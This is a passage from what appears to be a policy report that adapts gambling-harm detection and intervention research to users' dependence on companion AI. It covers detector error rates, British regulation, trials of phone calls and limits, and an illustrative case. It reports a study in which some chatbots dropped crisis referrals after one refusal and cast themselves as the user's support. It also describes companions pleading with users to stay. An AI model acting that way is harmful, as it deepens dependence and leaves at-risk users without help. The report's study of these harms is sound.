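Adding survey answers raised the range to 0.76–0.85. Most of the improvement came from asking how many gambling accounts the person held and how satisfied they were with their gambling. The operator could not have found either answer in its own records. A companion AI provider might likewise learn a lot by asking users whether they talk to other companions and whether they are happy with how much they use companions.

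Marionneau and colleagues found more basic problems in their review of 31 academic studies and 11 commercial models. Most of the academic models matched behaviour to harm in the same period, so they identified harm that had already happened. Thirteen studies attempted some forecasting, but usually only for the next day. Some also relied on surveys about the past, so in effect they tested how people described their earlier behaviour.

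All 31 studies also combined detailed records over longer periods, typically one to 12 months. This may suit research, but an operator that sees only monthly totals can't respond during a night of heavy losses. A companion AI provider would have the same difficulty with a user whose wellbeing deteriorated sharply over a week.

Marionneau and colleagues could not properly assess the 11 commercial models because their developers published so little. One vendor's platform could use the same customer groupings to choose protective measures, target promotions and stop customers leaving. A companion AI provider could likewise use a dependence score to identify which users would pay most to keep a companion.

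The review concludes that existing models are good at finding the roughly 1% of people with severe problems but probably miss many with milder ones. It also cites a study by McAuliffe and colleagues, who applied the gambling industry's markers of harm to two groups of online sports bettors and found that fewer than 1% ever crossed any risk threshold.

Marionneau and colleagues suggest this could mean that the thresholds were too high or the markers badly chosen. The bettors may also have been at unusually low risk. Ghaharian and colleagues cite estimates that 1.4% of adults worldwide, and about 16% of people who play online casino games or slots, meet criteria for problem gambling. The 16% estimate isn't for sports betting, so the gap between 1% and 16% doesn't measure how many people the markers missed.

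Vendors claim much better results. Ghaharian and colleagues found claims of accuracy above 80%, of 87% and above 90%. Nobody can say which model is best, because the companies may define risk differently, test on groups with different proportions of problem gamblers, or test on the data they used for training. No independent body reviews the claims, and there is no shared test data. Even a true claim of 90% accuracy can mean little, because if 10% of customers have a problem, a model that never flags anyone is right 90% of the time.

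### A hypothetical detector for a million users

Suppose a companion AI service has 1,000,000 users and harms 1% of them, or 10,000 people. Its detector flags 80% of the harmed users and 5% of the rest.

Of the 1,000,000 users, 10,000 are harmed. The detector flags 8,000 of them and misses 2,000. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 unharmed users, which is 49,500 people. Only about 14% of the 57,500 flagged users are harmed, because there are 99 unharmed users for every harmed one.

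Changing the threshold moves the errors from one group to the other. The figures in this table are also hypothetical.

| Threshold | Harmed users caught | Other users wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged users who are harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 9,500 (95%) | 198,000 (20%) | 207,500 | About 5% |
| Middle | 8,000 (80%) | 49,500 (5%) | 57,500 | About 14% |
| High | 5,000 (50%) | 9,900 (1%) | 14,900 | About 34% |

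With the high threshold, the provider would bother far fewer people unnecessarily but miss half of those it was harming. The right choice depends on what happens to a flagged user. Asking someone how they are doing does little harm if they were flagged by mistake, but closing their account could cause real distress. A provider could therefore use a low threshold for gentle steps and a high one for drastic steps.

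The share of flagged users who are harmed depends on how common harm is, as well as on the quality of the detector. If the service harmed 5% of users, the middle threshold would flag 87,500 people, about 46% of whom would be harmed. If it harmed 0.15%, only about 2% of flagged users would be harmed. If a regulator required half of every detector's flags to be correct, safe services would find the test much harder to pass than dangerous ones.

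A second check would help. Suppose all 57,500 flagged users answered a short questionnaire that was as accurate as the detector and made unrelated mistakes. It would confirm 6,400 of the 8,000 harmed users and wrongly confirm 2,475 of the others, so about 72% of those confirmed would be harmed users. It would also miss 1,600 harmed users whom the detector had caught. In practice, many people would ignore the questions or play down their problems, and the questionnaire might well misclassify some of the same users as the detector.

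### Britain's minimum number of interactions

A regulator usually can't see which at-risk users an operator has missed. Britain partly solves this by setting a minimum number of customer interactions in paragraph 14 of its gambling code. The Gambling Commission bases that minimum on the rate of problem gambling for each activity in the 2018 Health Survey for England.

An operator that offers several activities must weight the rates by how much it earns from each. Suppose the rate were 4% for casino games and 2% for betting, and an operator earned three-quarters of its income from casino games and the rest from betting. Its combined rate would be 3.5%, so with 100,000 customers it should interact with at least 3,500 a year. The Commission tells operators to check their progress every month. It expects them to exceed the minimum, since they should also be reaching people who are at risk but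 don't yet have a gambling problem.

The check counts interactions without testing whether the operator chose the right people. In the example of a million companion users, a provider could meet the minimum of 10,000 interactions by contacting 10,000 people at random, of whom only about 100 would already be experiencing harm.

Regulators couldn't yet set even this crude minimum for companion AI. Britain's rates come from a population survey with standard questions, but researchers have no agreed questionnaire or cut-off for harm from companion AI. Vasiliu reports estimates of AI dependence among students, but they are too inconsistent to serve as a rate. The rate probably also differs between a general assistant and an app that sells romantic relationships.

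The rate of harm would have to come from an independent survey of a random sample of users, ideally repeated for each type of service. Providers' own detection figures can't supply it, because a provider with a poor detector would find few harmed users, report a low rate and so give itself an easy target.

### Questionnaires for dependence on AI

Researchers have produced several questionnaires that such a survey might use, but many of them measure closeness or heavy use, which can be harmless.

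The LLM-D12 scale, for instance, has a section on "relationship dependency". Its items, as translated in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026), include sharing details of one's private life with the AI, treating it as a genuine companion and feeling less alone when talking to it. The widow could agree with all three and still benefit from using the AI.

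The HAABI scale, which measures emotional bonds with AI, has a similar limitation. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) reports that HAABI scores correlated at 0.27 with daily time using AI, 0.44 with the share of conversations that were emotional, and 0.53 with people's sense that AI helped them flourish. A provider that treated a high score as a warning would flag many people who thought they were benefiting, and the scale can't show whether they were mistaken.

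Zhang and colleagues used the Chatbot Intensity Scale for Character.AI. It combines daily time with questions about pride, routine and whether the person would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared, so someone who enjoys chatbots as a hobby could score highly. The scale in *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) measures companionship itself, including whether the user sees the relationship as one between two social beings.

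The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale comes closer to measuring harm. Its 11 items cover preoccupation, difficulty controlling use, interference with tasks and sleep, and hiding use from other people. In the original validation study, higher scores were associated with depression and psychological distress. Suh and colleagues used nine of the items and added one. The answers were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.87, where 1 is the maximum), which suggests that the items measure something in common but doesn't establish that a high score identifies a harmed person.

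Suh and colleagues left out the items on failed attempts to cut down and on anxiety when ChatGPT is unavailable, because they overlapped with another questionnaire in the survey. A regulator would want to keep the item on failed attempts, since loss of control is one of the clearest differences between the student and the widow.

Most of this research also concerns general assistants. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), which compares dependence scales with young adults' own accounts, notes that very few of its participants used chatbots for companionship. To produce something like the PGSI, researchers would need to give companion users a questionnaire, interview the same people clinically, and find the cut-off score that best separated those who had been harmed from those who had not.

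### What OpenAI already detects

OpenAI has published figures on three kinds of distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives separate estimates for users and for messages:

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide | 0.15%, with explicit signs of possible planning or intent | 0.05%, with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent |
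| Emotional reliance | 0.15%, with possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07%, with possible signs of an emergency | 0.01% |

Fraser and colleagues reported the suicide figure as a number of conversations, but OpenAI counted about 1.2 million users, and one person may have several such conversations in a week. The two suicide figures also use different definitions, since only the one for messages includes implicit signs. Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

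These numbers depend heavily on OpenAI's definitions. OpenAI counts users as emotionally reliant if they show signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A looser definition would produce a much larger number.

OpenAI acknowledges that signs this rare are hard to measure and that it must accept some false positives to find enough real cases. It does not say what share of flagged users were at risk or how many at-risk users it missed. Expert judgment is also an imperfect benchmark, since clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT had responded well to difficult conversations.

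Phang and colleagues describe an earlier OpenAI system in more detail. It used a language model to run up to 25 checks on each conversation. Five broad checks looked for themes such as loneliness, vulnerability and possible dependence. If one of these was positive, the system ran narrower related checks, such as whether the user was seeking support or ChatGPT had used a pet name.

In one version, a single message that triggered a check flagged the whole conversation, which makes false positives more likely in long conversations. Suppose each harmless message had a 0.5% chance of triggering a check by mistake, independently of the others. A conversation with 10 such messages would have about a 5% chance of a false flag, and one with 200 about a 63% chance. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this bias. A companion AI provider would have to do the same, because its heaviest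 users would otherwise appear more at risk simply because they write more.

Phang and colleagues found with their system that a small group of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. They intended the system to describe patterns across many users and did not present it as "a high-precision description of individual interactions". A duty of care would require the provider to assess each person in that group, and the system would need much stricter testing before it could be used for that.

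OpenAI has since begun to connect warning signs from separate conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short model-written notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can use later for a limited time. In tests that spread the signs across several conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm.

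This could help in a case like Adam Raine's, but the summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The student's dependence develops over many conversations, and the new system was not designed to detect it.

### What reading conversations adds

Usage logs can show that a student is online at 3 a.m., but a provider would need his messages to learn that he has missed classes and wants to stop. Ghaharian and colleagues point out that two gamblers can behave identically and face very different risks because of circumstances the gambling operator can't see. Companion AI users often describe such circumstances without being asked.

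*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test of whether software can find such signs. The study used 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. Human readers looked for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and, separately, for signs that the relationship with the AI had caused or worsened harm.

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of transcripts, but visible harm appeared in only 10.5%. Some of the behaviours were mild. The most common was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which included a user asking a character about its life as a spy. A provider that flagged everyone who showed any of the behaviours would flag most of its users.

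The 10.5% figure can't be used as the missing rate of harm for companion AI, because the participants were volunteers and many of their chat histories were very short. The most common harm was negative emotion, which included moments of frustration with the chatbot. Transcripts also can't show harm that users never mention, such as losing touch with a friend.

Nguyen and colleagues then asked three open-source language models to find the 14 behaviours. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases found). For 12 of the behaviours, at least one setup reached the study's minimum of 0.70. The best scores were 0.78 for emotional dependence, 0.93 for letting the AI decide emotional questions and 0.96 for claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs.

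No setup detected any cases of the other two behaviours, compulsively returning to the AI and no longer needing to talk to other people. These are two of the signs that a provider under a gambling-style duty would most need to detect. They were also the rarest in the study, with one and five examples, so the study mainly shows that researchers need more data on them.

The successful scores would probably fall in real use. One in five messages in the test sets showed the behaviour, but only about 1.4% of users' messages showed signs of emotional dependence. A hypothetical detector with 80% precision and 80% recall in such a test, close to the result for emotional dependence, would wrongly flag 5% of the messages without the behaviour. Among 10,000 messages from real use, it would find 112 of the 140 real cases and raise 493 false alarms, so its precision would drop to about 19%. It might do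 somewhat better, because the researchers deliberately included difficult examples in the test.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) shows how such false alarms arise. It tested software that sorted conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan by purpose. The software found 78% of the conversations in which people were mainly expressing themselves, but only 35% of the conversations it put in that category belonged there. Many of the rest mixed something personal with a practical request. Someone who writes "I'm so stressed about this interview, please fix my CV" probably just wants help with the CV.

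Human readers disagree about emotional conversations too. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a language model labelled 391,000 messages from people who had experienced delusional spirals with chatbots. Its agreement with the researchers was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the researchers' agreement with one another was only 0.61. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a model's agreement with two human readers of companion chats was 0.70 and 0.59, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.66. Better software could not fully solve this problem, because people would first have to agree on what to look for.

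Role-play also makes it harder for companion apps to detect users at risk. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of their 155 transcripts by hand because they consisted only of storytelling, in which a character's despair need not be the user's own. A provider with millions of users would have to make that distinction automatically. If it ignored everything that looked like fiction, it could miss users who can only express their own distress through a character.

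Monitoring might make users less open with the companion. Phang and colleagues protected privacy by having software read the conversations and keep only the labels, but users who knew that certain words could lead to restrictions might still avoid them. The companion would then be less useful as a confidant, and the provider would lose its best source of information about which users are at risk.

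Where privacy law or users' trust required it, a provider could read fewer conversations by using logs to select a smaller group of users and asking them directly. A student who had tried to quit three times might well admit it, but someone with a growing delusion might insist that everything was fine, and the conversation itself could then be the provider's only warning.

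## Intervening with users at risk

After flagging a user, a provider has to choose a response, knowing that many of the people it flags are probably fine. British gambling operators use increasingly strong actions, from showing a pop-up message to closing the account. Researchers have tested several of these actions on gamblers, but almost none on companion AI users.

### The British ladder of actions

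The Gambling Commission divides the actions into five strengths. The table sets possible companion AI equivalents beside them.

| Strength | Gambling examples | Possible companion AI equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | Pop-ups or emails about limits; figures on the customer's own spending | Figures on the user's own hours and spending; break reminders |
| Medium | Phone calls; details of support services; less direct marketing | A call or live chat with a trained person; details of support services |
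| Medium-strong | Requiring the customer to set a spending limit; showing them fewer products | Asking the user to choose a time limit; changing the companion's manner |
| Strong | Setting a limit or a time out for the customer; no direct marketing or new bonuses | Imposing a time limit; gradually withdrawing the companion |
| Very strong | Ending the relationship | Closing the account |

Operators normally move to a stronger intervention when a gentler one hasn't worked. But if the first sign of harm is serious, the first response should be strong too, even if the customer has only just registered. For example, if a new customer tells the support desk that she has just gambled away her rent, an operator that sends her a pop-up about deposit limits and then waits a week to see what happens would not be following the guidance.

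Software can take the first strong step, such as blocking further deposits, because staff may not look at the account for hours. The block can stay in place until staff decide what should replace it.

A gambling operator that can't reach a customer it is worried about may suspend the account until they talk. This makes sense because the customer at least stops losing money with that operator. Suspending access to a companion AI for the same reason could take away a distressed person's main source of comfort.

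### Phone calls and letters to people who lose the most

The best evidence for any of these steps comes from Norway's state-owned operator, Norsk Tipping. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial among the 0.5% of the operator's customers who had lost the most in the previous year. The researchers sorted 3,009 of them into 1,003 groups of three, matched by sex, age and losses, then randomly assigned one member of each group to a phone call, one to a letter and one to no contact.

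The callers had trained in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that encourages people to find their own reasons to change. They asked customers to guess how much they had lost over the year, then offered to tell them the real figure. They also explained how to set limits or take a break, and helped anyone who wanted to. The average call lasted six minutes. The letter included most of the same content.

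The trial's main measure was theoretical loss, which is the amount staked multiplied by the share of stakes that the game keeps on average. Someone who stakes 10,000 kroner on a game that pays back 95% has a theoretical loss of 500 kroner, whether they win or lose. Actual losses vary with luck, so theoretical loss is a better guide to how much a person is gambling.

Over the next 12 months, theoretical loss fell by 30% in the phone group, 13% in the letter group and 7% in the group that nobody contacted. People chosen because they had a very bad year tend to lose less the next year anyway, so subtracting the 7% leaves a reduction of 23 percentage points for the call and 6 for the letter.

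These percentages appear to come from a per-protocol analysis, which counts only people who received what the researchers assigned them. It kept the 596 of 1,003 groups where both the call and the letter got through. Staff completed calls with only 633 of the 1,003 people they were meant to phone. People who answer and agree to talk may be more ready to change than people who don't, and nobody knows which members of the no-contact group would have answered. If the call reduced losses by 23 points among the 63% who took the call and did nothing for the rest, the average effect on everyone assigned a call would be about 15 points, which would still be large for a six-minute conversation.

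The Swedish evidence is weaker. Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, studied similar calls by Svenska Spel, comparing 1,420 customers whom staff reached with 1,504 they could not reach in three attempts. Over the next four weeks, 10% of the first group set or lowered a limit, against 5% of the second, and 11% excluded themselves from gambling, against 8%. Some of these exclusions may have lasted only a day. Theoretical losses fell by about 25% in the first group and 19% in the second.

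The researchers did not randomise these customers. They also left out 241 people who answered the phone but didn't want to talk, which removed some of the least willing customers from only one side of the comparison. They thought it would be ethically difficult to withhold calls from high-risk gamblers for a trial, though the Norwegian researchers had done so. Three of the four authors worked for Svenska Spel.

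*The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) compared 1,592 customers whom the Dutch national lottery operator had emailed or phoned with similar customers it had not contacted. Over 30 days, deposits fell further among the contacted customers in 62% of the email comparisons and 66% of the phone comparisons. The difference between email and phone could be due to chance.

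Auer and Griffiths treated anything above 50% as a sign that contact worked, but this threshold may be too low. They compared each contacted customer with the average of several others, and a few very heavy gamblers can raise an average. If nine people deposit €100 and a tenth deposits €1,100, the average is €200 and nine of the ten are below it. Contacted customers could therefore fall below the average more than half the time even if the email had no effect. The study also had to leave out many of the heaviest spenders, because the operator had contacted them all, leaving no similar customers for comparison.

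### Self-tests, limits, breaks and self-exclusion

Interventions that involve no conversation with staff have generally worked less well. Jonsson, Lakew and Lindner (2025), in *Mandatory verses voluntary self-tests for new online casino customers*, randomly assigned 1,825 new Svenska Spel customers to a compulsory self-test, up to four invitations to take one, or neither. The test was completed by 39% of the compulsory group and 5% of those invited. Completion in the compulsory group was limited because customers could avoid the test with the browser's back button.

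People who were required to take the test took less care over it than those who volunteered. About a third spent under three seconds per question, compared with a tenth of the volunteers, and 46% answered zero to every question, compared with 27% of the volunteers. Only about 30 people took the voluntary test, so these comparisons are rough. Neither version changed how much people gambled, perhaps because 86% of those who finished were told they had no problem. The compulsory test did not make customers leave either. A companion AI provider could likewise collect more answers by making a questionnaire compulsory, but it should not treat a score of zero as proof that someone is well.

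Feedback and education have had mixed results. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Electronic Screening, Brief Intervention, and Referral to Treatment* (Wright, Quigley and Dymond, 2026) studied 83 British gamblers, some of whom received online screening and personalised feedback. Both groups improved over 12 weeks, with no significant difference between them, so without a comparison group, the feedback would have looked effective. *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players* found that neither a video nor a quiz changed how much people gambled.

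Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024), in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, reviewed 55 studies published up to July 2022. In one, heavy gamblers who chose a deposit limit reduced their spending more than those who didn't. They may already have decided to cut down, so the limit itself may explain little of the difference. Only 1.3% of customers in that study had set a limit. In another study, messages about limits raised the share who set one from 0.08% to 0.71%.

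Compulsory breaks may need to be long. A 90-second break after an hour's play made no difference to 7,190 Norwegian gamblers. When another operator imposed an hour's break on British customers who had deposited ten times in 24 hours, the share who stopped gambling rose from 0.1% to 45% on the day of the break. Short breaks might even backfire. In a laboratory study of 141 students, cravings to gamble rose after a three-minute break and rose more after an eight-minute one.

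Self-exclusion helps some people, but many return. Riley and colleagues cite one scheme in which about a third of members gambled at a venue that was supposed to exclude them, and a study in which more than two-thirds of online poker players came back after their first exclusion. A seven-day exclusion reduced cravings but not gambling. The student who keeps deleting and reinstalling his companion app has, in effect, already tried short self-exclusions, so another week off would probably not be enough.

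### What the gambling studies leave out

The phone and email studies measured gambling with one operator. None measured whether customers' debts, health or relationships improved. A customer could spend 30% less with Norsk Tipping and still be unable to pay the rent, or could gamble the money on another site instead. Switching sites is less worrying in Norway, where Norsk Tipping has almost 80% of the regulated market, than in Sweden, where Svenska Spel's online business has many competitors.

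State-owned operators ran the Norwegian calls and both Swedish interventions. Norsk Tipping had no say in the design of the Norwegian trial or what the researchers published, which makes the result more credible. But a private company has more to lose when its highest-spending customers cut back, so it may be less willing to make the calls. Riley and colleagues cite a study of gambling venues in which staff intervened appropriately in only 7% of cases where a player showed signs of a problem. Most of these studies followed players for only about a month, though the Norwegian trial followed them for a year.

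British regulation has a similar weakness. The Gambling Commission's guidance defines the impact of an intervention as a change in gambling activity that the intervention could have caused. It recommends following up a sample of customers with a problem gambling questionnaire, but only as good practice.

This would be a worse mistake for companion AI. A gambler who stakes less usually loses less, which is a benefit in itself. If the housebound widow halved her hours with her companion and spent the freed time doing nothing, a provider that measured only usage would record a success even though she might be no better off.

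### The nearest thing to a trial of time limits

No trial appears to have tested usage feedback, break reminders or time limits on companion AI users. The closest test concerns general assistants. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on another device.

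Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of consulting ChatGPT. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. People with older accounts benefited more, but people who used ChatGPT for more hours a day did not.

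These results make time limits worth testing on companion users, but they don't show that limits would help them. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations were relationships or personal reflection. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users. Companion users with few friends may have nobody else to ask for everyday help, such as a recipe. Dropout was also higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%), which could have distorted the comparison.

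Break reminders have even less evidence behind them, although several American states require them for children. A reminder is weaker than the 90-second gambling break that had no effect, because the user can ignore it. It may also reach the wrong people. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how this changes over time, may reveal dependence better than session length. Someone who opens an app 40 times a day for five minutes at a time uses it for over three hours, but would never see a reminder that appeared only after three hours of continuous use.

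A provider could test usage feedback cheaply by copying the Norwegian callers. It would ask users to guess how many hours they had spent with their companion last month, then show them the actual total. A gambler who learns that he has lost £9,000 has an obvious reason to cut down, but the widow might feel only embarrassed to learn that she had spent 120 hours with her companion. Asking whether she is happy with the total would be kinder than telling her it is high, and the provider would learn more from her answer.

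### Changing the companion's manner

A provider could also make the companion less intense for a flagged user, for example by stopping unprompted messages or romantic talk. A trial by Kirk and colleagues offers some encouragement, because participants gradually came to find the colder versions more engaging. But each participant had the same version from the first day, so the trial did not test how users react when a warm companion they have grown attached to becomes cold.

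Making a warm companion colder could be much worse for a user than giving them a cold one from the start. *From Reliance to Overreliance* reports that users accustomed to a certain kind of affection could be hurt when it changed. One wrote, "I don't know what changed between us". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance, describes how a model update can make a companion seem like someone else even when the account and conversation history are intact.

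Even a consistently cold companion may be hard to leave. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to their AI. About 16% of those who did so with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. A provider would therefore do better to tell the user what it is changing and why, and to start with behaviour that draws people back, such as unprompted messages. It probably shouldn't start with the companion's memory, because giving the AI access to earlier conversations had little effect on attachment in the trial. Deleting them might upset the user without making them less dependent.

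### Contact with a person

The Norwegian trial is the strongest reason to try having a person call users at risk, though nobody appears to have tested such calls on companion users. In one study, daily texting with a human peer relieved loneliness more than texting with an AI companion, although *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Regular contact with a person might therefore help an isolated user more than a single call about their usage.

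Providers may object that they can't afford to call users at risk. In the hypothetical service with a million users, the detector flagged 57,500 people. A six-minute call to each would take 5,750 hours of staff time and cost about $290,000 at $50 an hour. If the service earned 44 cents per user per month, as Character.AI did, this would be about 5% of its annual income of $5.3 million. Training and unanswered calls would add to the cost, and six minutes is short for a conversation about dependence. If a questionnaire first narrowed the group to 8,875 people, half an hour with each would take about 4,400 hours.

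The caller would need to explain why the company was in touch, and the user could find the call intrusive if the reason was that software had read their messages. The Gambling Commission reports that customers often respond better to information about their behaviour than to being told what to do. It also suggests that operators transfer customers who want help to a support service during the same call. This would suit a companion AI user who had finally agreed to talk to someone and might not pick up the phone again.

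### When a user refuses crisis help

American laws require crisis referral more often than any other intervention, and chatbots now almost always make the initial referral. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, each beginning with a simulated user disclosing suicidal thoughts. The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply 99.7% of the time.

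The simulated user then refused up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

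Persistence alone is a poor measure of care. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it, although suicide-intervention training emphasises this question. The chatbots that gave up soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support, which could deepen the dependence that a duty of care is meant to reduce.

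A chatbot can also err by withdrawing. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) tested an open model, OLMo-2-32b. The model invited users to continue the conversation in only 14% of its replies to disclosures of suicide risk, and did so less often as the conversation went on. A person who had just admitted wanting to die could easily take the lack of an invitation as rejection.

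Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions and safeguards that consumer apps may add, and their users were simulated, so none could be helped or harmed. Nobody knows how many times a chatbot should repeat a referral. But a law that requires only a referral would barely distinguish the 17 chatbots, while a scripted test of what happens after the referral would reveal large differences. A regulator could reasonably require providers to run such a test on every new version and to bring in a trained person when a user in danger keeps refusing help.

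### The student, from first flag to review

Suppose a provider applied the ladder to the 20-year-old student who talks to his AI companion from midnight until 4 a.m. The waiting times between steps are illustrative, since no trial has established how long they should be.

In the first week, the provider's system detects that he has been online past 3 a.m. on 12 of the last 14 nights and has just reinstalled the app for the third time. He has given no sign of suicidal thoughts. A night-shift worker might have the same log, so instead of imposing a limit straight away, the provider sends a message that shows him his hours, asks whether he is happy with them and lets him reply. The widow might get a similar message and answer that she sleeps well and still phones her sister. The provider would then not contact her about it again unless something changed.

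He replies to the message that he has tried to stop and can't. This step would have failed if he had closed the message without answering and the late nights had continued. Since he has reported losing control himself, there is little reason to continue with messages for another month. The provider invites him to choose a limit, and he picks a 1 a.m. cut-off. A trained staff member also calls him that week to ask about his sleep, his classes and who else he talks to, and asks directly whether he has thought about suicide. He says he hasn't, and accepts the number of his university's counselling service.

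If a user switches off his usage limit on the third night, that is a sign that the intervention has failed. Opening a second account would be another. So would spending fewer hours on the app while his messages grew more desperate, though a provider that tracked only usage would mistake this for progress.

In the fourth week the provider imposes the 1 a.m. cut-off. It gives him several days' notice, explains the reason and tells him how to ask a person to review the decision. The companion also stops sending unprompted messages and pleading with him to stay. He starts sleeping, but moves three of his four hours of use to the afternoon and still misses classes. The provider then sets a daily limit of three hours and reduces it by an hour every fortnight, pausing if he seems to be getting worse. Nobody appears to have tested gradual reduction with companion users, though it sounds safer than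 a sudden stop.

After three months, a member of staff reviews the case with the user. They discuss his sleep, attendance and friendships, and repeat a short questionnaire. The staff member also asks whether he now uses another companion app, because a move to a competitor would look like a complete recovery in the provider's records. If he is well, they can agree to relax the limits. Otherwise, the provider should help him find treatment before it considers closing the account.

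If he mentioned suicide at any point, the provider should stop these steps and respond to the crisis at once. A trained person should join the conversation, and the provider should lift any time limit that would end it. In an emergency, the provider may need to contact the emergency services, as British gambling operators must be prepared to do when a customer talks about self-harm.

### The danger of closing an account suddenly

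The strongest action against gambling harm is blocking the account, which is often also the safest because it stops the losses. Closing a companion account, however, stops the provider from seeing how the user is doing, and a suicidal person who loses access at 2 a.m. may have nobody else awake to talk to.

Users who lose access to a companion after answering honestly may conclude that they were punished for telling the truth, and say less to the next person or chatbot that asks. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), some Character.AI users report intense grief after a chatbot became inaccessible. An isolated user has fewer people to turn to with that grief, and may replace the companion the same night with one from a company that does no monitoring.

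Failing to intervene is sometimes more dangerous than intervening. If a companion is encouraging a user to kill themselves, the provider must stop those replies immediately. It can do this without locking the user out, by switching the companion to a safer mode and bringing in a member of staff. The provider can then delay closing the account until the user is out of immediate danger, knows when they will lose access to the companion, has had the chance to save their conversations, and is in contact with someone who will still be there afterwards.

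## Limiting revenue from harmed users

A companion AI provider that helps a user cut down may lose income. This conflict of interest is sharper in gambling, where operators earn what their customers lose. Several countries therefore require operators to help customers who may be at risk and also limit what operators can earn from them.

### How much gambling income comes from people with problems

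In Connecticut, the 1.8% of people with gambling problems provide 21.5% of the revenue from all legal gambling. Vixio takes these figures from a study by Gemini Research for the state's mental health department. The share of revenue from people with gambling problems ranges from 12.4% for lottery products to 51% for sports betting.

At-risk gamblers make up another 4.9% of residents. CT Mirror reports that problem and at-risk gamblers together provide nearly 71% of revenue, so at-risk gamblers alone provide about half. News reports sometimes treat the two groups as one. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024) mentions only problem gamblers in its headline, but its 90% figure includes at-risk gamblers too.

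To make such estimates, researchers usually ask a sample of people how much they spend, give them a problem gambling questionnaire, and calculate the share of reported spending that comes from people who score above a threshold. This method relies on people's memory, which can be inaccurate. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) cites a study that asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost there in the past 30 days. Only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure. People may also report what they staked instead of what they lost, and surveys using paid online panels tend to overestimate how common problem gambling is.

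Account records avoid errors of memory, but they don't show who has a gambling problem. Forrest and McHale obtained a year of transactions from about 140,000 British accounts with seven operators, and found the operators depended heavily on a fairly small number of customers. In an earlier online casino study they cite, the 5% of players who staked the most provided 49.4% of the operator's net winnings.

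Many high-spending gamblers are not problem gamblers. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, describes a survey in which 4.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all spending, but only 29% of those high spenders were problem gamblers. Problem gamblers made up 2.8% of the sample and accounted for 18.8% of spending. A limit aimed at the high-spending group would have missed more than half of the problem gamblers.

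Problem gamblers account for about a fifth of revenue in the two surveys, and probably more for some online products. An operator with Connecticut's mix of customers would give up almost 11% of its revenue if it helped its problem gamblers halve their losses.

### British rules on marketing, VIP schemes and the levy

Britain bans gambling operators from marketing or offering new bonuses to customers who show strong indicators of harm. These customers can still deposit money unless the operator also sets a limit or closes the account.

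Since January 2026 the Gambling Commission has also restricted bonuses for all customers. Operators often require customers to stake a bonus many times over before withdrawing any winnings from it, and the Commission has capped this at ten times. Under a 50-times requirement, a customer with a £10 bonus had to stake £500. An operator can now require at most £100.

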